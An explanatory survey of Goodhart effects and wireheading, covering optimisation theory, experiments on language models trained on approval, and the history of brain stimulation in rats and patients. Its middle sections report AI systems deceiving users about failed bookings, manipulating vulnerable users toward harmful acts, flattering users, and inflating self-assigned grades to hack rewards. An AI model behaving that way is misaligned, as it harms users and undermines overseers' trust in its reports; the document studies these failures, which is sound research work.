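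They also work through a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values. Value cannot fall below zero, and its average is 1. If the error were independent of value, selecting for very high scores would bring the expected value back to 1, but with this dependence the expected value falls to zero. It also falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case might suggest. So the effect of selection can't be predicted from the thickness of the tail without also knowing how the error relates to what people care about.

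### What happens to everything the goal leaves out

One reason to expect the highest-scoring outcome to be extreme is that the things people value compete for resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the human, but each uses up part of a limited budget. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level.

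The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes. That would raise the score, so the robot could not have reached its final state yet.

In the paper's example, a recommendation system produces advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being. The same arithmetic applies to a person's pleasure, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Suppose the value of a life is the sum of these four, none can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best life has 5 of each, for a total of 20. An AI that counts only pleasure doubles it to 10, which forces the other three to zero and halves the life's total value to 10.

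A second theorem gives the conditions under which the human's loss can grow without limit, whichever attributes the robot's goal includes. Roughly, every sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example with four goods, the loss is limited because no good can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that an omitted attribute reaching its minimum is not necessarily bad in itself.

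The assumption that every attribute uses up resources is a strong one, because some good things help to produce others. An AI that counted only pleasure might promote friendship as long as company was one of the best ways of pleasing people, and the theorem would not apply during that time. It would begin to apply once the AI found a way of producing pleasure without friends, so that friendship only used up resources. Direct stimulation is the obvious candidate.

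They also describe two conditions under which an incomplete goal benefits people. The robot can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or the human can keep revising the robot's goal, provided that the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the human can respond. Both conditions stop the robot from trading away what its goal omits. An AI that had taken control and was following its own standard would not need to accept revisions.

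### How much an AI would have to know about human values

A modern AI may learn enough about what people want that its goal omits little. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much it would have to learn. The paper considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and agents capable enough to find the best available plan.

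Marklund and colleagues compare two ways a robot can fail. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective rearranges the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels. On this definition, only a very capable agent can cause a catastrophe, because it must do worse than the useless robot.

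Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* measures how much better the real objective has to perform than an arbitrary one. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. Then *D* is about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits.

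That is half a megabyte, about as much text as a novel, which is a manageable amount. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if particular outcomes are far harder to attain, and Marklund and colleagues think they are. For a coding agent, they treat an outcome as an entire history of requests, data and logs, and suggest that a safe objective might take millions or billions of terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is provides no information about any other. Human values do not fit this assumption, because someone who learns that people do not want to live in vats can infer that they do not want to live in slightly larger vats. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes, but they still assume that an agent cannot generalise from one group to another. So the theorem explains how a capable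 agent could go wrong with an objective that seemed detailed, but it does not show that an AI trained on vast amounts of human writing would know too little about human values.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a little information about human preferences can be enough for some objective to do better than the untrained baseline, if the agent's optimisation is limited. The column for heavy-tailed error shows a similar pattern, with value highest at a modest score.

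### Whose proxy is it?

Edge instantiation is the claim that the highest-scoring outcome tends to be an extreme one, and extremal Goodhart explains why a high score at that extreme may be worth little. Either can occur without the other. For example, the world now has zero smallpox cases, the lowest number possible, and hardly anyone regrets that extreme. And a school's exam results can stop reflecting what its pupils know long before every pupil has full marks.

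Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and the goal that the optimiser intends. This definition doesn't apply to an AI that measures welfare by its own standard and values pleasure for its own sake, because its measure isn't a proxy for some further goal. When such an AI fills its share of the universe with stimulated brains, its measure still matches what it values.

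In *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), Heather Roff likens AIs that learn by maximising a reward to hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each action by the pleasure it produces. She argues that the repugnant conclusions in ethics and the unwanted behaviour in AI both follow from the internal logic of maximising. The comparison is relevant even if a reward signal is nothing like pleasure. A convinced follower of Bentham who prefers a long enough life as an oyster to a human life is applying the theory correctly, not making a measurement error.

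Something an AI values for its own sake can still be a proxy from its developers' point of view. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who changes an agent's goals, usually with an incentive, so that the agent pursues the regulator's measure. The agent then searches hard enough to push the measure into a range where it no longer tracks what the regulator wanted. They call this a non-causal cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed the snakes. Developers could be in the regulator's position if they wanted people to flourish, rewarded signs of happiness in training, and ended up with an AI that valued those signs for their own sake.

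The mathematics applies whether the AI's measure is a proxy or its real goal, because *V*, *X* and the omitted attributes are related in the same way in both cases. The prospect of correction differs, however. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal effects as mistakes that should be avoidable, which is reasonable for an optimiser that knows its measure is a proxy. Such an AI could discount very high scores, stay close to familiar cases, or ask people what they think. An AI whose measure is its real goal would gain nothing by that measure from these precautions, unless the measure already counted what people want.

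## What happens when current systems are optimised for human approval

Developers already train language models on a stand-in for human satisfaction. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly with the reward model. Interest is also growing in training directly on user ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks. These systems are far weaker than the AI in the argument, and their training rewards approval rather than welfare, but researchers can optimise them more strongly and measure what happens.

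### Optimising against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested what happens when a language model is optimised against an approximation of human judgment. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxies, which were reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

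The researchers used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

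The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the change in gold score, *R*:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults cancel it. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score would peak when the proxy was used to pick from about 1,400 answers. Using it to pick from 200 billion would be no better than taking the first answer.

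The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for straying from the original model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Optimising a larger language model raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same distance. They tried only two sizes of language model, so this is weak evidence that capability makes no difference.

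If a proxy's error were independent of the true score and both followed normal distributions, the gold score would never fall, as the normal-error column of the earlier table shows. The gold score did fall, so at least one of these assumptions must have been wrong. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy has to score answers unlike any it was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the scores of two other reward models, which also supports this explanation.

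The experiment's main weakness is that its labels came from the gold model rather than from a person. It shows how a proxy diverges from the labels it was trained on, but people also give labels that don't match what they want, and the experiment could not detect that. In addition, the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate whoever was scoring them.

More feedback allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain is roughly

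σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(*pM*)}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true scores, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes ln(*pM*), further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If *p* is 1, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. A developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

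They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, all built from more recent open models. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln *M*, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

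The theory assumes that learning the quality of one answer gives the proxy no information about any other, the same unrealistic assumption that Marklund and colleagues make. Real networks do generalise, but the peak still grew slowly. Aouad and colleagues used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted answers from an existing model rather than training a language model on the proxy's scores.

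### Training on the ratings of simulated users

A language model that talks to the person rating it can also raise its score by influencing that person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, talk with users simulated by other language models. These users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings, repeating the cycle until ratings stopped improving.

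They built four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to offer advice on how to do it.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
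- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, after which they rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

In the booking and advice conversations, the chatbot went beyond flattery and changed what users wanted or did. When a booking to New York failed, it could avoid a complaint by talking the traveller out of wanting to go. In the advice conversations, it changed what people did because their actions affected the later rating. Both behaviours are small versions of making people easier to satisfy, and they appeared after only a few rounds of training by a method that explores by random sampling.

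Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so the researchers ran versions in which only some users did, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also occurred when the model was given other cues and not told that anyone was gullible.

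Such narrow targeting is hard to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. Mixing in safety data, even as much as three quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although the model's test results improved.

Using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better and often reduced the bad behaviour. In therapy and politics, the judge caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the judge let through. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then talked more users out of booking, which seems harder to detect.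 This resembles Yudkowsky's example of the flooded cauldron.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This looks like an AI caring about people by its own standard, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The researchers call it motivated reasoning, because training had rewarded the harmful advice and the justification appeared along with it.

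The researchers invented the vulnerable users, and they concede that the advice set-up in particular is unrealistic. Their result shows that a small minority can be enough if the model can recognise them, but the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people chatbots can manipulate. Training several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, had similar effects. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real raters that wrong answers were right.

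### Real users and recommender systems

OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind with real users in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

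Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, the episode shows that approval in a short trial can rise while a model gets worse for its users.

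Recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a video or news site, have a similar incentive, because they can get more clicks by changing what people want to click on. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans in which recommenders learned to influence simulated users in this way.

An AI may influence people without having an incentive to. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people who repeatedly took advice from truthful AIs that never coerced them. Small random biases in the advice could build up and narrow people's options. When the AIs could also affect what people valued, people's goals changed drastically, even if the AIs had only a tenth or a hundredth as much influence as everything else in people's lives. The paper suggests hard limits on how much an AI may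 influence values. How much real people's goals would change depends on how quickly their values respond to advice, which the modellers had to assume.

The experiments support the last premise of the argument on a small scale. The option that scored highest on approval was often one that people would have objected to, and sometimes it involved changing the person. But the experiments offer little evidence about whether an AI will have a goal concerning human welfare, or what standard it would use to judge welfare. All of these systems pursued ratings, clicks or some other reward, and none needed a goal about human pleasure to behave as it did. A model that learned to encourage a user's drug habit because the user gave it good ratings might have no goal concerning the user at all.

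### Systems that wirehead themselves

An AI can also go wrong by interfering with how its own reward is computed or observed, which doesn't involve people at all. In machine learning this is called wireheading, a term that comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit sums and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. In one condition, each model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a control condition, the model did not grade itself.

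When a model grades its own work and the grade is its reward, theory predicts that it should always give itself full marks. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. Full marks earn 1 every time, so each honest attempt earns at least 1 − *r* less on average, however much weight the model puts on future rewards.

Llama's summaries came close to this prediction. When it set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was around 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, but the gap was still about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward. Much of the gap was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and roughly 0.37 came from the incentive. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer when an answer is right. Mistral inflated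 its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

The experiment made cheating extremely easy because a model only had to write a higher number. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist this or exploit it more subtly. Separating the grade from the reward removed the immediate incentive to cheat, but a model that understood its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

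A limit on the reward caps how much an agent can gain by cheating. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with agents in simple grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need *h* started at 0.5, and the agent's total drive *D* was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent's extra reward at each step was the fall in *D*.

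Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't go below zero, no agent can earn more than 0.75 from relieving its needs. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero at once. With this action available, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

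Charging the agents for each use of the action changed the result. These are the figures for the main task in one of the settings:

| Reward | Runs that learned the task |
| --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and needs, no reset action | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped the agents learn until the agents could satisfy them without effort. After that, agents with needs did worse than agents without them. Yet giving up on the task was not the best way to earn reward on any layout Metoyer checked. On every one, an agent could have used the reset once or twice, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46 in total. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their needs stayed low, and their actions remained close to random.

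The agent failed to learn the task, which a stronger optimiser would have finished, so this result doesn't support the view that strong optimisation leads to wireheading. It does count against relying on a cap alone, because a cap limits what an agent can gain by cheating but doesn't ensure that the agent learns to do anything else. The cap on welfare in the earlier budget model failed for a different reason, because the AI was a perfect optimiser that used stimulation to save resources.

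Metoyer wrote down predictions before each later round of training, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One was that agents would keep resetting their needs despite a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected 3 of 20 runs to learn the task with that penalty, but all 20 did. Some agents also repeatedly dropped a key and picked it up again to relieve the same need, and this became more common in the main task as needs grew faster. Metoyer expected it in 12 of 20 runs of the second task at the fastest rate, but no agent was still doing it at the end of training. A formula meant to predict when it would happen also failed. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from resetting outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal, but has not tested this. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, so agents trained with a different one might not fail in the same way.

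### Inputs that raise an AI's measured wellbeing

People have also searched for ways to raise a measure of wellbeing in AIs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call functional wellbeing, the extent to which an AI behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They tested 56 models (Fortune, 2026). In one of several measures, models rated emotions such as happiness and calmness from 1 to 7 (Center for AI Safety, *ML Safety Newsletter 20*). The researchers also asked models to look back on different conversations, and inferred from the answers how much each conversation was worth to the model. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), an outside assessment, notes that these preferences seemed more coherent in larger models.

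Kindness and creative work raised the scores, while insults and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules lowered them. The researchers then optimised inputs directly for a high score and called the results *euphorics*. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the study, says these inputs were text strings, images and soft prompts. A soft prompt is a set of numbers fed into a model in place of words, so it need not correspond to anything a person could type. The researchers report that euphorics did not reduce the models' abilities.

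Ren and colleagues also made inputs that lowered the score, called *dysphorics*. The project's site describes a distorted collage with overlapping aggressive text and digital noise, apparently one of these inputs. They advise against scaling up this work by default, in case the low scores matter morally, although they say current AIs are not necessarily conscious.

Like an electrode, a soft prompt can produce the measured result without the kindness or interesting work that normally accompanies it. But the researchers were looking for such inputs, so their success shows that the score can be raised this way, not that an AI trying to make someone happy would choose to do it.

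## Electrical stimulation of reward areas in animals and people

Neuroscientists have electrically stimulated the brain's reward areas in rats, monkeys and psychiatric patients since the 1950s. Their results are the best evidence on whether an AI could give people maximal pleasure by stimulating their brains. The term *wireheading* comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which a wirehead is someone addicted to electric current wired into the brain's pleasure centre.

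### The discovery

James Olds and Peter Milner began implanting electrodes in rats at McGill University to study a midbrain area that controls sleep, according to Olds's account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Researchers at Yale had recently found places in the brain where stimulation makes an animal avoid whatever brought it on, and Olds half expected to see the same. Whenever his rat approached a certain corner of an open field, he pressed a button that sent a quarter-second burst of current into its brain. The rat kept going back to the corner instead of avoiding it. Olds went home that day and announced a real discovery, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999).

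An x-ray suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, a region towards the front of the brain. Nobody confirmed its exact location, as Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) note in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. A rat stepped on a pedal and received a current lasting at most half a second. The current shut off even if the rat held the pedal down, so the animal had to let go and press again to get more. It got no other reward, and the current never came on unless the rat pressed.

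When the pedal did nothing, rats still pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in front of the only opening in the box. After that they pressed five times an hour or less. With rewarding current they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best sites, they learned to use the pedal within a minute or two and then pressed it once or twice a second. How often they pressed depended heavily on where the electrode was:

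| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | around 5,000 |
| Just in front of the hypothalamus | around 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | around 200 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst and sex.

Rewarding sites were easy to find. In an early experiment, researchers placed 76 electrodes roughly at random in the midbrain and forebrain of rats. The rats worked to stimulate 36 of these points and avoided stimulation at 11. Stimulating the other 29 had no effect on their motivation.

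A stronger current reaches cells farther from the electrode's tip, but it did not always make rats press the lever more. At one septal site, pressing jumped to its full rate at 10 microamperes and stayed there up to 150, apparently because the rewarding cells lay in a narrow band surrounded by neutral tissue. In the middle of the hypothalamus, pressing rose, dipped and rose again as the current spread into cells whose stimulation is unpleasant.

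Olds wondered whether the rats were seeking the current, since a small box might simply produce a compulsion to press the pedal. He tested this with a maze that had the pedal at the far end. Each day's first run came before the rats had received any stimulation that day. It took them over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 on the fourth, so they had remembered overnight where the current was and went to get it.

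### Pain, exhaustion and hunger

To measure how strongly rats wanted the current, Olds put a pedal at each end of a box with an electrified grid between them. After three presses at one end, a rat had to cross the grid before it could press three more times at the other, and Olds increased the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured much stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. In some cases, the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

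Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for stimulation as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Pallikaras and Shizgal also repeat an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered the current. In the story, a mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place rigged up a landing-gear motor to pull the device away.

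Rats with septal electrodes stimulated themselves much less persistently. A rat that pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. Accounts of rats pressing until they collapse apply only to some electrode sites.

In experiments such as Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), hungry rats had only about an hour a day to press for food. The bar for stimulation was available during the same hour, so eating meant giving up stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour on stimulation and ate too little to survive. Popular accounts usually leave out these conditions when they repeat the best-known claim about these animals, that they starve to death beside a full food tray. The result does not show that a rat with food available all day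 would starve, because it could press for stimulation for hours and still have time to eat.

Hunger may also have made the current more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when its hypothalamic electrode was on also pressed eagerly to turn it on, and that depriving rats of food often made them press much more. At such sites, the current seems to act on a starving rat's hunger system rather than provide an unrelated pleasure. This is one reason to think, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests, that the current produces wanting more than enjoyment.

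The desire for stimulation can also fade quickly. A rat that has just received free stimulation works harder for more. In one experiment that Pallikaras and Shizgal describe, thirsty rats chose between a maze arm that led to water and one that led to stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had just received some for free, but after a long enough delay they chose water. So an animal that ignores its needs while it is being stimulated may attend to them again once the stimulation stops.

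### What pressing measures

Early researchers often assumed that faster pressing meant greater reward. But a rat can press only so fast, so any current that keeps it at top speed appears equally rewarding. Pressing also depends on effort, so adding weight to the lever changes how much a rat presses even when the current stays the same.

Shizgal's group therefore varied both the strength of the stimulation and how long a rat had to work for it. The rat had to hold down a lever for a set total time to earn a burst of current, and it could stop to rest, groom or explore whenever it liked. The share of its time spent working rose with the strength of the stimulation and fell as the required time increased. A plot of this share against both variables forms a surface like the corner of a plateau. The researchers can tell from the direction in which a drug moves the surface whether the drug changes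 how strongly the current drives the reward system or something later, such as how much effort a reward seems to be worth.

This method has changed how researchers understand stimulation. Since the 2000s, they have been able to make particular brain cells sensitive to light and then switch them on through an optical fibre, a technique called *optogenetics*. Rats work vigorously for light that activates only the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger central to motivation. This seemed to confirm an older theory that electrical stimulation is rewarding because it ends up activating these same neurons. If so, a drug that makes dopamine last longer should shift the surface in the same way for electricity and for light. The drug made the rats seek both more eagerly, but it shifted the surface differently for each. Pallikaras and Shizgal propose that the two kinds of stimulation reach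 the brain's system for pursuing rewards by separate routes.

If they are right, an AI would have more than one way to make people seek stimulation, and it would need a better measure than behaviour to tell how much pleasure each way produced. Even the improved method only measures how much time an animal will give up for a reward, and the animal cannot report how the reward feels.

### Heath's patients

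People can describe how the stimulation feels, and the psychiatrist Robert Heath collected some of the earliest descriptions at Tulane University in New Orleans. He began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He left the electrodes in for a few days at first, and later for years.

His most famous subject, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19, when allowed to stimulate his own brain, pressed the button for his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested each time the researchers took the device away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal. In *Septal stimulation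 for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972), Moan and Heath add relaxation and confidence. They also wrote that he reached "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" (quoted in BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*).

The 1,200 presses come to about one every nine seconds. Rats with electrodes at the best sites pressed more than ten times as often. According to Gizmodo, the psychologist Kent Berridge later reviewed the records and doubted that B-19 was enjoying himself as much as the pressing suggested.

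Other patients gave more mixed reports. For seventeen weeks, a man with narcolepsy carried a stimulator that counted how often he stimulated each of several points in his brain. According to HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, he used a septal button most and said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious, but the button greatly relieved his narcolepsy. A man with epilepsy also pressed a septal button most often, and enjoyed it. These seem to be the two patients in Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), which concluded that patients will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure.

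Some of the more convincing evidence that stimulation can change mood comes from a patient outside Heath's programme who had no button to press. The neuroscientist José Delgado and his colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, in a reserved man with epilepsy. Within 30 seconds he became talkative and friendly, and he later told jokes and sang loudly. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes. The same thing happened in three sessions, and only when they stimulated that part of the brain. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that after the first time the researchers knew what the current would do, yet there is no record that the patient wanted it done again.

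They make a similar criticism of a 1963 experiment by Heath's group on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers kept changing which electrodes his lever and button activated. Their report never states that he consented or that he understood what the experiment was for.

B-19 did agree to take part, but he was in police custody for possessing marijuana at the time. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual and hired a prostitute to have sex with him while his brain was being stimulated. Heath claimed that the change lasted, but a later review of his work casts doubt on this. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

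Heath put electrodes in the septal regions of nineteen people with schizophrenia and reported that thirteen improved markedly or significantly. Other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group. Two of the nineteen died of brain abscesses after the operation, according to an article in The New York Review of Books that cites the psychologist Alan Baumeister. *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (proto.life, 2018) reports that Heath also gave LSD and bulbocapnine, a supposed brainwashing drug, to African-American prisoners who did not know what they were taking. For decades he denied testing bulbocapnine on a prisoner, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*.

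Professional journals and newspapers praised the Tulane research for almost twenty years before public criticism began in the early 1970s, as Baumeister (2000) recounts in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*. Most of what is known about B-19's pleasure comes from a psychiatrist who wanted the experiment to succeed, and B-19 himself had strong reasons to cooperate. It is reasonable to believe that B-19 wanted the current, since he protested when he lost it, but it is less certain that he felt euphoria.

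### A patient who could not leave the button alone

Doctors later saw compulsive self-stimulation in a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She controlled the stimulator herself and found that turning it up gave her erotic sensations. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes her case.

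At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access, but each time she demanded the stimulator back after a short break. Over the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety, sometimes drank excessive amounts of water, and became almost completely inactive, according to the passage from the report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She also had several episodes of irregular heartbeat.

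Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Scans of their patient showed that the stimulation increased activity on both sides of her brain, although the electrode was only on the right.

Her case is the closest human counterpart to the rats that pressed until they were exhausted, but it is only one case, and it doesn't make maximal pleasure look appealing. The AI might rate her days with the stimulator very highly if it counted only the erotic sensation, but badly if it also counted her anxiety and her repeated pleas for someone to take the device away, even if it placed no value on her family life.

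### A patient who asked to be happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes another case, that of a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, had helped with his symptoms. When the implant's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10.

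| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts his ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety came back. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which gave him roughly normal levels of happiness and anxiety and would not drain the battery too quickly.

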